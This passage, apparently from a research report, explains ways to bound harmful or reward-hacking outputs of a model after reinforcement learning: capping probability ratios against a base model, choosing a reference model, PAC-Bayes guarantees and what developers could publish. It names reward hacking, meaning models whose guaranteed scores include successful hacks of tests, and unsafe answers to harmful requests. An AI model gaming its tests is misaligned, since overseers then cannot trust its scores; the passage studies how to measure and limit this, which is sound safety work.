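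A developer could avoid this measurement by capping the ratio when the model is in use. The trained policy generates an output y, which has probability π(y) under that policy and p(y) under the base model. For a chosen constant c, the software keeps y with probability c·p(y)/π(y), or always if that number is above 1. Otherwise, it replaces y with a fresh output from the base model. Kept outputs contribute at most c·p(y) to the probability that the user receives y, and replacements contribute at most p(y), so no output becomes more than c + 1 times as likely as under the base model.

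However, harmless changes of wording also count against the cap. If a policy's typical response is 170 nats from the base model, the software would discard nearly all of the policy's responses, and users would in effect be talking to the base model. Capping the ratio only for the harmful event would avoid this, but enforcing that cap would require software that recognizes the harm.

### Which model counts as the base

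Developers often start reinforcement learning from a model already trained on another model's answers, and the Countdown-Code experiment showed that those answers may contain the harmful behavior. VibeThinker-3B gave unsafe responses to 15.44% of harmful requests before Latif and colleagues began training it. Even if the amplification factor relative to that model were at most ten, the unsafe rate could reach 100%.

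An earlier version of a model isn't always safer. Latif and colleagues also tested the published training stages of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on requests that a model should refuse. On one benchmark, the version that had only learned to predict text gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of requests. In the branch trained to follow instructions, the rate was 3.0% after fine-tuning on examples and 3.9% after the final reinforcement learning stage. The final rate is 1.3 times the fine-tuned model's but a tenth of the text-prediction model's.

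The fine-tuned model is usually the better reference for harms that fine-tuning suppresses. An earlier model may be better for hacks that fine-tuning introduces, although the trained policy will probably diverge more from it. The bounds hold for any reference, so a developer can measure against several and use the lowest bound for each harm.

None of these references is the trusted policy, and nobody can compute the probability that a programmer would write a particular patch. A developer can therefore measure how far training has moved a policy from its base model, but has to rely on argument to judge how far the base model is from the people it imitates.

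### Guarantees that need neither input

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, offer a guarantee that depends on neither a base rate nor a KL divergence. It belongs to a family called PAC-Bayes bounds, and it relies on the idea that a small change to a model can't memorize many training problems. Suppose training used m prompts drawn at random, the model's accuracy on them is R̂, measured with n answers to each, and the change to its weights compresses to C bits. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, its accuracy R on new prompts from the same distribution satisfies

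$$R \;\ge\; \hat R - \left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With 450,000 prompts, 64 answers to each and a change that compresses to 5,000 bits, the formula subtracts about 7 percentage points at 95% confidence. Ordinary reinforcement learning changes far too many parameters to compress this well. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a model normally, taught a second model with very few adjustable parameters to imitate it, and rounded those parameters. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

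This is a bound on reward, so if the score comes from tests that a model can hack, the guaranteed accuracy includes successful hacks. But the formula works for any score within a fixed range, so a developer could instead give each output a 1 if a detector found no hack in it. If the detector found no hacks, the formula would guarantee only that the rate of detectable hacks on new prompts is below about 7%. By comparison, finding no hacks in 300 answers to fresh prompts would give a limit of 1%.

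The size of the change in bits also doesn't measure how far the model's behavior has moved. Zhu and colleagues used no KL penalty when training the first model, and a few adjustable numbers can alter every answer a model gives. Their guarantee applies only to the training distribution, so it doesn't cover contexts missing from a training log.

### What a developer could publish

For others to check a bound, a developer would have to publish enough for them to recompute both the base rate and the divergence. For the base rate, this includes the reference model, the list of harms, the prompts, the sampling settings, the number of outputs and how many the grader flagged. The grader's error rate matters too, because when harms are this rare, its mistakes can outnumber them.

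The useful measure of divergence is the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for each complete output, with both the average and the largest values reported for training and deployment prompts. Outsiders would also need both models' token probabilities to repeat the calculation on their own prompts. Latif and colleagues released code and results but not the trained weights, so nobody else can compute their model's divergence in ordinary chat.

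For a coding model, a checkable claim might be that a named base model produced none of the listed hacks in 300,000 outputs on prompts sampled from real use, and that software in deployment keeps every output's amplification factor below 1,000. If both parts were true, the listed hacks would make up at most 1% of outputs on such prompts, with 95% confidence.
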